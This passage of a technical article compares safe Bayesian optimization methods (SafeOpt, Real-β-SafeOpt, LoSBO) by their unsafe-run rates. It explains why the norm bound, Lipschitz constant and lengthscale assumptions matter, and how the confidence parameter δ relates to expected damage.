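A band can fail without causing harm, so they also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. They gave it a valid Lipschitz constant and set each threshold slightly below the function's average value. In the table, final performance is the recommended point's height above the threshold, as a share of the greatest possible height above it.

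| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, proven multiplier, B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, proven multiplier, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, proven multiplier, B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
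| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The figure of 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000 is for the worst function. The average is much lower, but a user doesn't know beforehand which kind of function the machine has. For the same reason, the second row's average of 0.86% is not enough, although it is below the 1% that the user asked for. The theorem guarantees at most 1% for every function of norm at most B, and this B was too low.

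Fiedler and colleagues call the version with a proven multiplier Real-β-SafeOpt. It uses the same kind of interval as Chowdhury and Gopalan's, but replaces the maximum information gain γ_T with the information gain of the points actually measured, which a computer can calculate exactly. With the correct inputs, it had no unsafe runs, but nearly a third of the runs never started. Doubling B raised that share to two-thirds, so choosing a very large B is not a practical solution.

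Real-β-SafeOpt is also vulnerable to a wrong lengthscale. In a test with Matérn kernels, roughly a tenth of the runs were unsafe when the assumed lengthscale was four times too long. (The published figures, 12.57% of all runs and 943 out of 10,000 for the worst function, can't both be right, because the worst function can't have a lower rate of unsafe runs than the average.) Performance hardly changed when the kernel was the wrong type but had the right lengthscale.

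A bound B on the function's norm that is correct for the true lengthscale can be too low for a wrong one. With a Matérn kernel, assuming a lengthscale four times too long can multiply the norm by up to 4^ν, or 8 when ν = 3/2, so a larger B would restore the guarantee. With a squared exponential kernel, there may be no large enough B, because a single bump has infinite norm when the kernel's lengthscale is more than √2 times the bump's own.

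### Certifying without the Gaussian process

Fiedler and colleagues' second proposal is Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It keeps SafeOpt's rule for choosing measurements but changes how the learner certifies points. After a reading y at x, the learner certifies every x' for which

y − E − L · d(x, x') ≥ h,

where E is a limit on the size of any measurement error. This is SafeOpt's Lipschitz test with y − E in place of the lower confidence limit, and the same proof applies because the true value at x is at least y − E.

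The Gaussian process is now used only to choose where to measure within the certified set. The user can set the multiplier to 2, or re-estimate the lengthscale after every reading, without affecting safety. A poor model only makes the search less efficient. The guarantee contains no δ because it holds with certainty if L and E are correct.

LoSBO had no unsafe runs in the tests and found better points than Real-β-SafeOpt. However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, so the results show how well the method works when L is right. They have not proved that LoSBO explores everything it could safely reach, and they suspect it doesn't in some unusual cases.

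The noise limit E rules out Gaussian noise, which has no largest value. If E is three standard deviations of Gaussian noise, the chance that at least one of 100 readings is too high by more than E is 13%. Bounded noise can also cause false alarms, because a reading at a barely safe point may fall below the threshold. Fiedler and colleagues therefore set E to twice the true limit, which keeps the readings at newly certified points above the threshold too. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows many other kinds of noise, but its method still needs a bound on the norm.

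*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a follow-up for control engineers, suggests getting L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Users still have to judge case by case whether this is reliable. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends LoSBO to several safety constraints and applies it to a safety-critical automotive problem.

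An engineer is more likely to know how fast a temperature can respond to a valve than to know the norm of the response curve. But L has to cover the steepest part of the function, and that part may lie where the danger begins. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its deviation from equilibrium by a constant a at every step. After 100,000 steps, a deviation of 1 has shrunk to 0.00005 if a = 0.9999 and grown to about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. Data from the stable side would give an engineer little idea of how large L has to be.

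### What the readings cannot rule out

The learner can't calculate B from its readings either, because a narrow spike can always hide between the measured points. For exact readings, this follows from a formula. Among all functions that fit the readings and have the value v at an unmeasured point x, the smallest possible squared norm is

‖μ_T‖² + (v − μ_T(x))² / σ²_T(x).

In the example with two readings of 0.5, under the correct lengthscale of 1, the posterior mean has norm 0.66. A function that dips to −0.3 at setting 1 needs a norm of at least 1.56, and one that dips to −10 needs at least 17.8. All three functions fit the readings perfectly, so the norm must be at least 0.66, but the readings set no upper limit. More readings narrow the gaps where a spike could be, but some gap always remains. The same argument applies to L, since a hidden spike can be arbitrarily steep.

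Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the many known formulas for the norm to see whether engineers could use any to choose B. They found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a value for B, except in trivial cases. Any method that estimates the norm from data must therefore assume something that makes hidden spikes unlikely or impossible.

### Estimating the lengthscale and the norm

When the lengthscale is unknown, Capone and colleagues start with a prior distribution over lengthscales, update it with the readings, and find a range that contains the true lengthscale with high probability. For any lengthscale in that range, the posterior standard deviation is at most γ times its value at the shortest. Here γ² is the longest lengthscale in the range divided by the shortest, or the product of these ratios if each coordinate has its own lengthscale. This γ is unrelated to the information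 gain.

If the range is 1 to 4 in the machine example, γ is 2. The learner doubles the standard deviation of 0.59, so with a multiplier of 2 the interval extends at least 2.4 on each side and setting 1 stays uncertified. The theorem also adds a term to the multiplier because the posterior mean depends on the lengthscale. With ten readings of 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, that term alone is 32. Capone and colleagues suggest using a smaller value if the posterior means are similar, but the user then has to judge how similar they are. Their method assumes that f is a draw from a Gaussian process with the right type of kernel and that the prior over lengthscales is correct. They see no obvious way to extend it to a fixed function.

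Other researchers estimate the norm with random functions. *PACSBO* (2024) assumes that the average norm of random functions that fit the readings exceeds the true norm. Tokmak and colleagues assume instead that the true norm is like one more draw from the same distribution. They generate 1,000 functions and set B near the top of the range of their norms. The estimate was too low for only two of 200 test functions, well within the 10% that the method allows. However, they built the test functions in much the same way as the random ones, so the assumption was close to true. They concede that in practice nobody can sample from the distribution that f came from, and that their method in effect puts a prior on f.

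They also compared their algorithm with SafeOpt on a function of norm 5. With B set to 1, SafeOpt made unsafe measurements, and with B set to 25, it didn't find the maximum in the time allowed. Their algorithm found the maximum safely. It also estimates separate norms for small regions around the measured points, since a single norm for the whole domain may be large only because of distant unsafe areas.

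Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) don't use B or L in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*. They generate many random functions and use the lowest and highest values at each point as the confidence interval. The functions can have jumps if the user expects them. The guarantee again requires the true function to come from the same distribution as the random ones, and it applies to each step separately, not to the whole run. They used this method to tune the controller of a real Furuta pendulum without a safety violation.

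A different approach avoids random functions but needs many more measurements. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) measures f on finer and finer grids and tracks the norm of the interpolant, which rises towards the true norm. If f is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the remaining gap shrinks like a power of the grid spacing, so the true norm can be estimated by fitting a curve and extrapolating. With up to 513 points in one dimension, the estimates were very accurate. But the upper estimate isn't a strict bound. For sin(2πx) under the roughest Matérn kernel, it was 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880.

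This method needs exact readings at points spread over the whole domain, all taken safely, so a learner that can't yet measure safely outside its seed set can't use it. It suits a function that is slow to compute but harmless to evaluate, such as the output of a complicated controller that engineers want to replace with a faster approximation.

### What δ means when one failure is very costly

With δ = 0.05, SafeOpt's theorem allows up to a 5% chance that a run includes at least one harmful measurement. The 5% is a probability for the whole run, not the share of measurements that are harmful, and the theorem doesn't limit how bad the harm is.

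Suppose a company expects to gain $20,000 from tuning a machine, and one unsafe setting would cause $1 million of damage. With δ = 0.05, the expected damage could be as high as $50,000, so the experiment may not be worth running. The company can be sure of gaining on average only if δ is below 0.02. If it tuned 100 such machines with δ = 0.05, the theorem would allow an average of five accidents.

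In theory, making δ much smaller raises the multiplier only modestly, because the multiplier grows no faster than the square root of log(1/δ). With a norm bound of 2, γ_T = 5 and the same noise level as before, lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the multiplier from 6.0 to 8.1. The learner then needs slightly less than twice as many readings for the same accuracy, and the expected damage drops to at most $1.

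But δ covers only bad luck with the noise. Suppose the company is 90% sure of its norm bound, and 13% of runs are unsafe if the bound is wrong, as for the worst function in Fiedler and colleagues' test with B = 2.5. The overall chance of an accident is then at least 1.3%, and the expected damage at least $13,000, however small δ is. LoSBO's guarantee contains no δ, but it has the same problem if the company isn't sure of L. To reduce this risk, the company needs better evidence for its assumptions or a way to limit the damage if they are wrong.

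If an accident does little harm, the shortcut may be reasonable. For some robots a crash just means a failed trial, and for those Fiedler and colleagues recommend methods that tolerate a few crashes and explore more boldly. They conclude that SafeOpt, as people use it in practice, is "cautious" rather than strictly safe. If a crash costs $500, an average unsafe rate of 3.95% means an expected loss of about $20 per run, assuming at most one crash in each.
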